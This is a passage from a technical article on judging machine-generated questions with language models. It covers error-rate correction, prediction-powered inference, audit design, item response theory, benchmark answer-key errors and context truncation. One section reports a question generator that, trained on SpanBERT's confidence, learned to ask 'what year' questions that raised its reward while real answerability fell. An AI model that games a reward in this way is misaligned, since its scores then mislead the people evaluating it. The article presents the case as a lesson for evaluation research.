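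Nguyen and colleagues' HotpotQA results showed the same pattern in a milder form, as questions that needed two passages scored below simpler ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make such an error much worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large marked the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 12.7 points behind on Mistral's raw marks. Correcting both models with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. This happened because $s - f$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's.

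Fiedler recommends reporting $s - f$ for each model, and the difference between the models' values, before comparing corrected scores. But these checks can miss errors caused by a shared correction. On mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the difference in $s - f$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

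Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge's errors can completely reverse a ranking. They consider yes/no tasks where one model's answers serve as the answer key for better models. The better models are right whenever that model is right, and sometimes when it is wrong. A better model loses a point each time it correctly answers a question that the key has wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. A generator loses points in a similar way when it writes sound questions that the judge can't answer.

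The rates can also differ between one generator's easy and hard questions. Suppose that $s$ is 0.90 on easy questions and 0.50 on hard ones, and $f$ is 0.10 on both. If half of the questions people check are easy, the measured $s$ will average 0.70. If 80% of the full set is easy and every question is sound, the pass rate will be 0.82, and the formula will give 1.2 instead of 1. Edwards and colleagues advise letting the error rates vary between groups in such cases. For questions, this means correcting each difficulty level separately and averaging the results, weighted by the number of questions at each level.

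### How difficulty affects the true-pass rate

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on the person and the question. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, uses only the difference between the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}$$

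If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) uses this model to estimate question difficulty for a generator that writes questions at a requested difficulty.

A judge's true-pass rate is the average of this probability over the generator's sound questions, assuming the comparison step makes no mistakes. If all the questions from a given generator were equally hard, the judge's ability in the example would be 2.2 units above the difficulty of generator A's questions and 0.4 units above the difficulty of B's.

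The model also shows how much we learn from a failure. Suppose that 70% of a generator's questions are sound and the judge passes 5% of the faulty ones. The last column gives the probability that a question is sound once the judge has failed it:

| Judge's ability minus difficulty | Chance of answering a sound question | Chance that a failed question is sound |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 70% |
| −1 | 27% | 64% |
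| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| +1 | 73% | 40% |
| +3 | 95% | 10% |

A judge whose ability is three units below a sound question's difficulty answers it correctly about 5% of the time. Such a judge fails nearly all questions at that level, sound or faulty, so its failure is almost no evidence of a fault, and the estimated probability that the question is sound stays at 70%. A failure by a judge three units above the question lowers that estimate to 10%.

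Fuller versions of the theory add a guessing parameter. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains this as the chance that a test-taker correctly answers a question that is much too hard for them. With four answer options, this chance might be 25%, and the weakest judge in the table would then answer about 29% of sound questions correctly. Many of those correct answers would be lucky guesses, and some faulty questions would also pass because the judge guessed correctly.

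To estimate difficulty, researchers need many people or models to answer the same questions. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), which introduced the theory to language-model evaluation, points out that a question nearly every system gets wrong reveals little about any of them. The Rasch model also assumes that the answer key is right. A more able judge may be less likely to give the target answer to a faulty question, so the Rasch curve no longer applies.

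### Measuring the errors and calculating an interval

To find $s$ and $f$, people label a sample of questions, called the audit set, as sound or faulty, and the evaluator counts how many in each group the judge passes.

Suppose the judge passes 620 of 1,000 new questions. In a separate audit, it passes 160 of 200 sound questions and 20 of 100 faulty ones. Then $s = 0.80$, $f = 0.20$ and

$$\hat g = \frac{0.62 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.70$$

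All three inputs are estimates, so the interval has to allow for error in each. A small error in $p$ changes $\hat g$ by $1/(s-f)$ times as much. The corresponding factors are $-g/(s-f)$ for an error in $s$ and $-(1-g)/(s-f)$ for an error in $f$. The three estimates come from different questions, so their errors are independent. We can therefore square the factors, multiply them by the variances of the three proportions, and add the results:

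$$\text{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{g^2\, s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-g)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions scored by the judge alone, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of sound and faulty audit questions. The terms in brackets are 0.000236, 0.000392 and 0.000144, which add up to 0.000772. Dividing by $0.6^2$ gives 0.00214, so the standard error is 0.046. The 95% interval is $0.70 \pm 1.96 \times 0.046$, or about 0.61 to 0.79.

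About 70% of this variance comes from the audit. Running the judge on a million more questions would only narrow the interval to about 0.62 to 0.78. To narrow it much further, the evaluator needs more human labels or a judge with a larger $s - f$.

The estimate quickly becomes useless as $s - f$ shrinks. If $s$ were 0.50 and $f$ 0.40, a generator with 70% sound questions would have a pass rate of 47%. With the same numbers of questions, the standard error would be 0.33, and the interval would run from about 0.06 to beyond 1.

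The calculation relies on a normal approximation, and according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval Rogan and Gladen built this way performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each audit group, and about two of each to the main sample. In the example, the interval is still 0.61 to 0.79, but the adjustment can change the result when there are only a few dozen audit questions.

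The formula also doesn't account for several questions sharing a passage. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by bootstrapping. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of review comments as similar or not, and many pairs came from the same scientific paper. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new error rates each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results. For generated questions, the evaluator would resample whole passages.

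### Designing the audit

The people who label the questions shouldn't know which ones the judge passed, because that could influence their labels. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checked a filter for ambiguous questions and hid from the annotator both the filter's verdict on each question and the set the question came from. For generated questions, annotators still need to see the text and the target answer.

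The simplest audit checks a random sample of everything the generator wrote, before any filtering. Some evaluators instead take equal numbers of passes and failures to see enough of both, which is fine as long as they then reweight the results. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document search, had researchers check 120 questions that a language-model filter had kept and 120 it had rejected. They found 108 of the kept questions and 59 of the rejected ones to be sound.

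The raw counts give $s = 108/167 = 0.65$ and $f = 12/73 = 0.16$. But suppose the filter keeps 80% of all questions. Each kept question in the sample then represents four times as many questions as a rejected one. Reweighting raises $s$ to 0.88 and $f$ to 0.44, so the filter accepts a much larger share of both sound and unsound questions than the raw counts indicate. The evaluator can also find $g$ directly by weighting the share of sound questions in the kept and rejected groups: $0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.49 = 0.82$. This avoids dividing by $s - f$, so a weak filter does not make the estimate unstable.

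A good generator produces few faulty questions. If 95% of its questions are sound, a random sample of 300 labeled questions will include about 15 faulty ones. The judge may catch artificial faults more or less often than natural ones, so deliberately damaging sound questions may not be a reliable way to get more. The shortage has a limited effect on the corrected score, because the uncertainty in $f$ is multiplied by $(1-g)^2$, which is 0.0025 when $g$ is 0.95. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten questions of each type as a pilot, then more of whichever type would narrow the interval most.

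The audit must also use the same procedure and count the same units as the score. If a question passes when the judge gets five of eight answers right, the audit has to apply that rule too, since error rates for single answers would be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tests automatic checks on agents that carry out transactions, reports this kind of mismatch in its own correction, where the error rate was for recurring patterns of faults but the score counted single turns of a conversation. In one batch the automatic check found no faults, and the paper concludes that only human labels could put any limit on the true number of faults.

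Reporting $s$ and $f$ separately is better than giving one figure for how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose 95% of a generator's questions are sound and a useless judge passes 95% of questions at random. The judge will agree with people 90.5% of the time, and its pass rate will match the true share of sound questions. But $s$ and $f$ are both 0.95, so the pass rate wouldn't change if the generator got worse.

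### Does the judge save any human work?

If people label a random sample of a generator's questions, the share they find sound is an estimate of $g$ that doesn't require a judge's error rates. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) used this method on a benchmark about British public health guidance. Reviewers checked a random 800 of roughly 8,000 questions and estimated that 5.5% were ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 7.3%.

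Suppose the 300 audit questions in the worked example were a random sample of the generator's output. People found 200 of them sound, so a simple count puts the share of sound questions at 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.72. That interval is much narrower than the one from the correction formula, which used the same 300 labels plus 1,000 verdicts from the judge.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is better than counting. If $s$ and $1 - f$ are equal, both must be above about 0.854, even with unlimited questions for the judge, and values just above that are enough only when $g$ is near one half. The judge in the example, at 0.80, is too weak. Lee and colleagues also tested seven models at predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the older GPT-4.1-mini was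 accurate enough.

A better way to combine labels and verdicts is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the share of audit questions that people found sound, $\bar y$, and adjusts it if the judge's pass rate on the large sample, $p$, differs from its pass rate on the audit set, $p_a$:

$$\hat g = \bar y + \lambda\,(p - p_a)$$

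The original method sets $\lambda = 1$. A later version, PPI++, uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, so a weak judge gets little weight. In the example, the judge passed 180 of the 300 audit questions, or 60%, and 62% of the other 1,000. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.43, which gives $0.667 + 0.43 \times 0.02 = 0.675$.

| Method | Estimate of $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
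| Correction formula | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| PPI | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.72 |

PPI++ has a slightly narrower interval than the other methods, about as precise as 400 labels would give without the judge. The original PPI does slightly worse than counting because it gives this judge too much weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes/no verdicts in large samples, and that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than either form of PPI. They also compare the methods on 414 to 494 human choices between pairs of chatbot responses, using 10% of the choices as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, while those from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, nearly the full range of possible values.

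With very few labels, even PPI++ can make the estimate worse, because the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same labels. As a rule of thumb, *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds $(m/2 - 2)^{-1/2}$, where $m$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.08 for 300 labels and 0.35 for 20. The correlation in the example, 0.58, exceeds both.

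#### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much human labeling a judge can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, an unbiased method can make $n$ human labels worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about one third, so 300 labels are worth at most about 450, however many questions the judge scores.

They then consider a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. For generated questions, this means the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the generator writes sound questions. If the judge agrees at least half the time, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. If 5% of the questions are faulty and the judge disagrees with people on 10%, for example, it makes more mistakes than there are faulty questions to find.

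The saving is often much smaller than that. For generator A, the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, and using it could make 100 human labels as useful as at most 164 without the judge. For generator B, it agrees only 61.5% of the time, and 100 labels could be as useful as at most 105. For a generator as good as B, a judge would have to agree with people more than 95% of the time to more than double the value of the labels, and this gets harder as generators improve.

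Dorner and colleagues tested judges on a multiple-choice benchmark and on human comparisons of chatbots. In these tests, yes/no verdicts could more than double the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The tests used models from 2024 and earlier, but the proof also applies to newer judges.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that the judge gives yes/no verdicts. Evaluators can sometimes do better by sampling each difficulty level separately, or by recording how many of eight answers were right instead of a single pass/fail result. In the multiple-choice tests, using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

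#### When old labels can be reused

PPI needs labels on a random sample of questions from the generator being evaluated. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. An evaluator who sees several faults and then asks for more labels on suspicious questions needs a method designed for adaptive labelling.

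The Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise, but it can reuse an old audit if $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Suppose a new version of the generator writes 90% sound questions and the judge still has $s = 0.80$ and $f = 0.20$. The judge will then pass 74% of the questions. The estimator gives $(0.74 - 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90$, the correct share. PPI with the old labels would add the old difference of 0.067 between the human and judge results, giving 0.81. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this reason, and in their simulations it stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the audit and the test.

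The condition that $s$ and $f$ stay the same is hard to satisfy with generated questions, because a better generator may well write harder ones. Using generator A's labels to correct generator B's score would give 0.59 with the correction formula and 0.66 with PPI, when the true value is 0.95. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its interval.

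The safest way to compare generators is therefore to have people label a fresh random sample of questions from each, then combine those labels with the judge's verdicts through PPI++. Reusing an old audit makes more sense for tracking one generator over time, provided that people label a few new questions at each difficulty level to check that $s$ and $f$ haven't changed. For evaluators who know roughly how bad a judge can be, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a compromise that estimates the error rates by maximum likelihood but keeps them within set limits.

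## When the questions are too hard for the judge

Judges fail a larger share of sound questions as the questions get harder. The item response model describes this pattern but not what makes a question hard. A question can be hard because it requires extra reasoning steps or knowledge the text doesn't supply, or because its material is unlike the judge's training data.

### What makes a sound question hard to answer

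One of the generated questions in Xie and colleagues' study is "John Stoltenberg is the former managing editor of a magazine published by which organization?" One sentence in the passage says that Stoltenberg edited *AARP The Magazine*, and another says that the American Association of Retired People publishes it. The judge has to find both facts and connect them. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and its mistakes at different steps are independent, it will answer 81% of two-step questions correctly but only 59% of five-step questions.

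Another question in the study is which country contains both 8 Spruce Street, a skyscraper, and the original World Trade Center. The passage places the first in New York City and the second in "New York City, United States". It doesn't state that the United States is a country, so the judge has to supply that fact, as people do without noticing. A medical or legal text leaves out far more because its author expects trained readers. A judge without that training will fail some questions that a specialist would find clear.

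A weak judge can also give a faulty question a high score. RQUGE gave "how long is a full moon" 4.95 out of 5. Mohammadshahi and colleagues class this as a knowledge error and suggest using larger and better models for both answering and scoring. But according to the passage, a full moon is an instant, so careful reading would have been enough to catch the fault. The judge may have matched "how long" to the only duration in the passage.

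Unfamiliar material also seems to make the score less reliable. UnifiedQAv2, the judge in RQUGE, was trained on SQuAD and on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, but not on MS MARCO, another dataset of web searches. RQUGE's correlation with human ratings of answerability was 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.78 on Natural Questions, but only 0.40 on MS MARCO. Part of the drop probably has another cause, because BERTScore, which doesn't use a judge, also fell, from 0.34 on SQuAD and 0.48 on Natural Questions to 0.20 on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO answers were also long, at 13 tokens on average, which makes them harder to compare.

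### Training a generator on a weak judge's confidence

Xie and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a generator's questions are too hard for the judge it learns from. They first trained a small generator on about 90,000 human-written questions from HotpotQA. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the generator receives a reward for each question it writes and becomes more likely to write questions like those that earned high rewards.

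The reward for answerability was based on SpanBERT's confidence in its best answer. SpanBERT seemed a reasonable choice because it had an F1 score of 83.4 on HotpotQA's human-written questions. The researchers subtracted $\ln 2$, the reward for a confidence of 0.5, from each reward. Training therefore encouraged questions on which SpanBERT was more than 50% confident and discouraged the rest.

They also tried a reward for fluency, a reward for relevance to the document, and all three together. Human raters, who didn't know which generator had written which question, then rated questions about 200 documents:

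| Generator | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the judge's confidence | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 |
| Trained on relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 |

Training on the judge's confidence lowered answerability from 0.67 to 0.46, about four standard errors. Someone who looked only at the automatic scores would have missed this, because the average reward went up and BLEU rose slightly, from 13.5 to 14.0.

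The share of questions that asked "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. Many HotpotQA questions ask for a date, and the researchers think SpanBERT had learned that such questions usually have an answer. One question that received a high reward was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?", about a book published in 1922. The Stoltenberg and skyscraper questions, which do have answers, received low rewards. Overall, the reward barely separated questions that people rated answerable from those they rated unanswerable, and its median was low for both groups.

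Xie and colleagues concluded that SpanBERT's ability was the main limit, and they expected the reward to work better once models improved at multi-step questions. This explanation is plausible for the Stoltenberg question but less convincing for the "what year" questions, because a better model might also be confident about 1922, the only year in the passage.

The study didn't test a stronger judge, so we don't know whether one would have helped. The reward also ignored the target answer, and SpanBERT might have guided the generator better if the reward had depended on SpanBERT's answer matching the target. Separating these explanations would require repeating the experiment twice, once with a stronger judge and the same reward, and once with SpanBERT and a reward for matching the target.

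The success of the relevance reward suggests a further explanation. The reward came from a classifier trained to tell human questions from faulty ones, such as questions about another document or questions containing the wrong name. SpanBERT was trained to answer human questions, and its F1 score measures how well it did that, not how it behaves when a question makes no sense.

Hosking and Riedel had already found in 2019 that higher rewards didn't always mean better questions. Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward correlates with human ratings before training on it. In their case, a few hundred ratings would probably have exposed the problem.

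### Finding out whether the question or the answer is wrong

When a judge's answer differs from the target, either the question or the judge's answer may be wrong. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) developed a way to tell which in *Reverse Question Answering*. They gave 16 language models an answer and asked each to write a question with that answer. Each model then answered its own question without seeing the target. The models had no passage to consult, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

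In one case GPT-4 had to write a question with the answer 488. It wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" and then answered its own question with 77. Since 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19 = 77, that answer is correct and the error was in the question.

The procedure makes three checks: whether the target answers the question, whether the model's answer does, and whether the two answers agree. Four combinations of results accounted for 91% of cases. In this table, the example with 77 is GPT-4's and the others are invented:

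| Target fits the question? | Model's answer fits? | Answers agree? | What went wrong | Example with the target 488 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | "What is 8 × 61?" Answer: 488 |
| No | Yes | No | The question | "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" Answer: 77 |
| Yes | No | No | The answer | "What is 8 × 61?" Answer: 478 |
| No | No | No | Both | "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" Answer: 75 |

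The pass rate depends only on whether the answers agree, so a bad question about prime numbers and a good question about multiplication count as the same kind of failure.

Balepur and colleagues attribute the remaining 9% to ambiguous questions and mistakes in the automatic checks. But one of the remaining combinations can also occur when the checks work properly. A model might write the prime number question for 488 and then answer it with 488. That answer doesn't fit the question, but it matches the intended one, so the faulty question passes. This is a good reason not to use the same model as generator and judge.

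The usual error depended on the type of answer. The researchers used 900 whole numbers, 743 numbers tied to a fact (such as the year a pope died), 900 well-known names and 900 obscure ones. With numbers, the models were much more accurate at answering questions than at writing them, by more than 80 percentage points for some models. The 2024 version of Claude Opus correctly answered its own invalid question in 33% of cases. For example, when given the answer "127 countries", it wrote a question about how many United Nations members have no veto in the Security Council. It then correctly answered 188, the 193 members minus the five with a veto.

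When questions involved obscure names, the judge's answer was wrong more often than the question was. A mismatch would therefore be a reason to suspect the question if it is about arithmetic, but the judge's answer if it is about obscure trivia.

Harder questions were also more likely to be invalid. When Balepur and colleagues read a sample of number questions from three strong models, the invalid ones often required several steps, while the valid ones usually needed one calculation or one fact. So a low pass rate on a generator's hard questions may reflect both the judge failing valid questions and the generator writing more invalid ones.

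The first two checks require a person or model that can reliably tell whether an answer fits a question. Balepur and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, with rules for checking numerical answers. GPT-4o's judgments of whether the target answer fitted the question matched human labels 90% of the time. This is good enough to compare types of question, but if a generator writes very few faulty questions, people have to do the checking.

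### When failure counts in a question's favour

People who build benchmarks often want questions that models can't answer, so they treat a model's failure as a sign of a good, hard question. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the best-known example, Humanity's Last Exam. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that models were already scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks. The first version, presented by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), admitted questions that leading models had failed.

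Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks. Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly when the exam came out.

The trouble with this admission rule is that models fail a question with a wrong answer key as well as a question that is too hard for them. A contributor who makes a mistake in the answer therefore makes the question more likely to get in. Suppose experts submit 900 sound questions and 100 with a wrong key. Models will rarely give the wrong answer in the key, so say they fail 95 of those 100. The share of faulty questions among the failures then depends on how good the models are at the sound ones:

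| Share of sound questions the models fail | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| 2% | 18 | 95 | 84% |

Only 10% of the submissions were faulty, but the filter can produce a set that is mostly faulty. The problem gets worse as models improve, because they fail fewer sound questions but still fail nearly as many faulty ones. Expert review can remove some of the faulty questions, but even experts miss many of them at this level of difficulty.

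#### What the audits found

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts reviewed each question and answer, models made eight attempts at it, and an internal team of experts made the final decision. They found 668 questions correct as they stood, repaired 1,143, and couldn't settle the remaining 689.

Some of the 1,143 questions needed a repair only to the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. We can estimate how many had a change to the wording or the answer by comparing a model's gain on those questions with its gain on all questions. On text-only questions with such a change, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, a gain of 38 points. On all text-only questions it rose by 10 points. If its score on unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 10/38, or roughly a quarter, of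 the text-only questions. The figures for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

One repaired question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when both models are the same. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because of small numerical differences between computations on the hardware. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

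Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair errors, which may have moved some of the new answers towards the answers models tend to give, so the gains could be somewhat too large. However, the models' stated confidence is evidence of real errors. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. The model had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong. Faulty questions may therefore explain part of the poor calibration that Phan and colleagues reported on the original exam.

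The exam's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The models had one attempt at each question and no tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

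Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. Specialist knowledge therefore seems to be the larger obstacle for these two models, at least when they have no text to consult. A judge that receives the source text would have some of that knowledge available. Opus 5.5 failed 32% of HLE-Diamond, and we can't tell from the score alone how many of those questions contain mistakes.

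Mathematics benchmarks have had similar flaws. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but in May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

#### What later attempts revealed about failed questions

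Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, kept returning to the questions that models had failed. Their 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions, and a question qualified only if at most three of five models solved it. The researchers then ran four rounds of tests:

| Round in 2026 | Models and attempts | Questions no model had solved so far |
|---|---|---|
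| 13 May | Ten models, one attempt each | 41 |
| 22 May | Three models, 20 attempts each | 16 |
| 2 June | Two stronger models, three attempts each | 2 |
| 28 September | Nine newer models or settings, one attempt each | 1 |

At least 40 of the 41 questions that all ten models failed in the first round had an answer that some model could find. An evaluator who took those failures as proof that the questions were bad would have discarded at least 40 usable ones.

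However, these counts use the corrected answers. During the second and third rounds, the question writers corrected four answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth case, both the model and the original key were wrong. An earlier AI-assisted review had led to 12 questions being revised and three removed. The failures came from both hard questions and wrong keys, and the writers had to recheck the mathematics to tell them apart.

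### Checking a sample of the failures

An evaluator can do the same with generated questions by giving a random sample of the failures to a stronger judge and to people. The stronger judge needs the same text and usually several attempts. If it has a 10% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. In the September round at Leipzig, the newer models failed four questions, two of which weaker models had already solved when given 20 attempts.

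A single failure doesn't show that a question is difficult. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on simple tasks in groups of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group.

The stronger judge may also need tools. Stump and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the Leipzig questions when it could run code. When it couldn't, it solved 68 and used up its token budget on repeated web searches.

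Repeated attempts help most if the evaluator keeps all the answers instead of counting only the best one. If the stronger judge gives the target answer most of the time, the question is probably sound and the first judge was too weak. If it repeatedly gives the same answer but not the target, the target may be wrong or the question may ask for something else. If its answers vary widely, the question may be ambiguous or still too hard. One match in 20 attempts is weak evidence when the answer is easy to guess, such as "yes" or a small number.

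People then have to check the sampled questions, including some where the stronger judge gave the target answer, because the judge and the target could both be wrong. Ideally, they see the competing answers in random order, without knowing which is the target, and decide which ones the text supports. They should be able to choose "neither", as the fourth correction at Leipzig shows. For specialist texts, they need to know the subject.

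Suppose the first judge failed 380 of 1,000 questions, and people check a random 100 of those failures. If they find that 37 of the questions are sound, about 140 of the 380 are probably sound, with a 95% interval of roughly 105 to 177. If the stronger judge answered most of those 37 correctly, it's worth using in place of the first judge.

The new judge should then score all 1,000 questions, not just the 380 that failed. Otherwise, faulty questions that failed could pass the second time, and faulty ones that passed the first time would not be rechecked.

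## When the text is too long for the judge

A judge can find the answer to a question only if it receives the part of the text that contains the answer. A long text may not fit into the judge's input, and even if it does, the judge may overlook the relevant sentence. Either way, sound questions fail and the pass rate falls, however good the generator is.

### Tokens, context windows and truncation

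Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a chapter of 4,500 words has roughly 6,000 tokens. A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once. The question and instructions use some of that space, as does the answer in most chatbots.

If the input is longer than the window, some programs stop with an error and others drop the tokens that don't fit. Dropping them, or *truncation*, is riskier because the judge still returns an answer and the evaluator gets a normal-looking score. *COVIDRead* (2021), a set of questions about COVID-19, included some passages of more than 2,000 tokens, but the BERT-type models used with it accept only 512 and never received the rest. The best of the project's own models matched the correct answer exactly only 29% of the time, and the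 researchers named the lost text as one probable reason.

Where the program cuts the text affects which questions fail. *Modeling Complex Event Scenarios via Simple Entity-focused Questions* (2023) puts the question after the text, so cutting the end would delete the question. Its program drops the earliest events instead. In its tests on long documents, *HeadMem* (2026) removes the middle. With a research paper, that would keep the abstract and the conclusion, and questions about the methods would be the most likely to fail.

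### What RQUGE cuts from a long document

RQUGE uses one model to answer the question and another to score the answer, and each has its own input. Hugging Face's *Answer Overlap Module of QAFactEval Metric*, the public page for the scorer, includes sample code that joins the question, the target answer, the judge's answer and the text, in that order. The code then truncates the input to 512 tokens. By default, the software cuts from the end, so it shortens the text and keeps the question and both answers. If the question and answers take up about 30 tokens, around 480 remain for the text.

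The judge, UnifiedQAv2, receives the question followed by the text. *UnifiedQA* (2020), which introduced its predecessor, used a limit of 512 input tokens in every experiment. This limit can be changed, since UnifiedQAv2 is a version of the language model T5, and *LongT5* (2021) ran ordinary T5 models on inputs of up to 6,000 tokens. The package that Mohammadshahi and colleagues released documents no option for text length, so evaluators have to check the code they are running to find the limit.

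Cutting the scorer's text probably does less harm than cutting the judge's. If the judge reads the whole document and answers "Warsaw", the scorer can still match that to the target answer. The scorer needs the text mainly when the two answers are worded differently. But the judge can't find an answer that has been cut from its input. Neither length limit matters much for single paragraphs, which RQUGE was designed for.

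### The highest possible pass rate

Suppose the judge's input is cut to the first 480 tokens of a 6,000-token document. If the evidence for the questions is spread evenly through the document, the judge has the evidence for only 8% of the sound questions (480/6,000). Unless it guesses, at most 8% of sound questions can pass. If it answers 80% of questions correctly when it has the evidence, only 6.4% would pass, even if every question were sound.

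Guessing would raise the pass rate without making it more informative. If the judge also correctly guesses the target for 5% of the questions whose evidence is missing, the true-pass rate rises to 11%. But if it also passes 5% of faulty questions, the two rates are only 6 percentage points apart, too close for the correction formula to give a useful estimate.

Truncation also favours generators that ask about the opening. In this example, the judge answers 80% of sound questions correctly when it has the evidence and passes nothing else:

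| Generator | Sound questions | Questions about the first 480 tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 6% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 43% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 40% |

Half of C's questions are faulty, yet its pass rate is about seven times A's. A generator with the same 512-token limit as the judge would behave like C, because it would not receive the rest of the document. Its pass rate could seem acceptable even though it asked no questions about 92% of the document.

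The loss is smaller if the answers tend to come early. *LongT5* tested T5 models on Natural Questions, where the answers come from Wikipedia. Raising the input limit from 512 to about 3,000 tokens improved the large model's F1 score only from 60.7 to 64.2. Wikipedia articles usually start with the main facts, and the model may also have learned some of the answers in training, so the loss may not be this small with a novel or a contract.

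### How much text a model can use well

Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a 6,000-token chapter fits easily. However, a model's *effective context length*, the length of text it can use well, is often shorter than the maximum it accepts. The effective length depends on the task and on how large a drop in performance the evaluator will tolerate.

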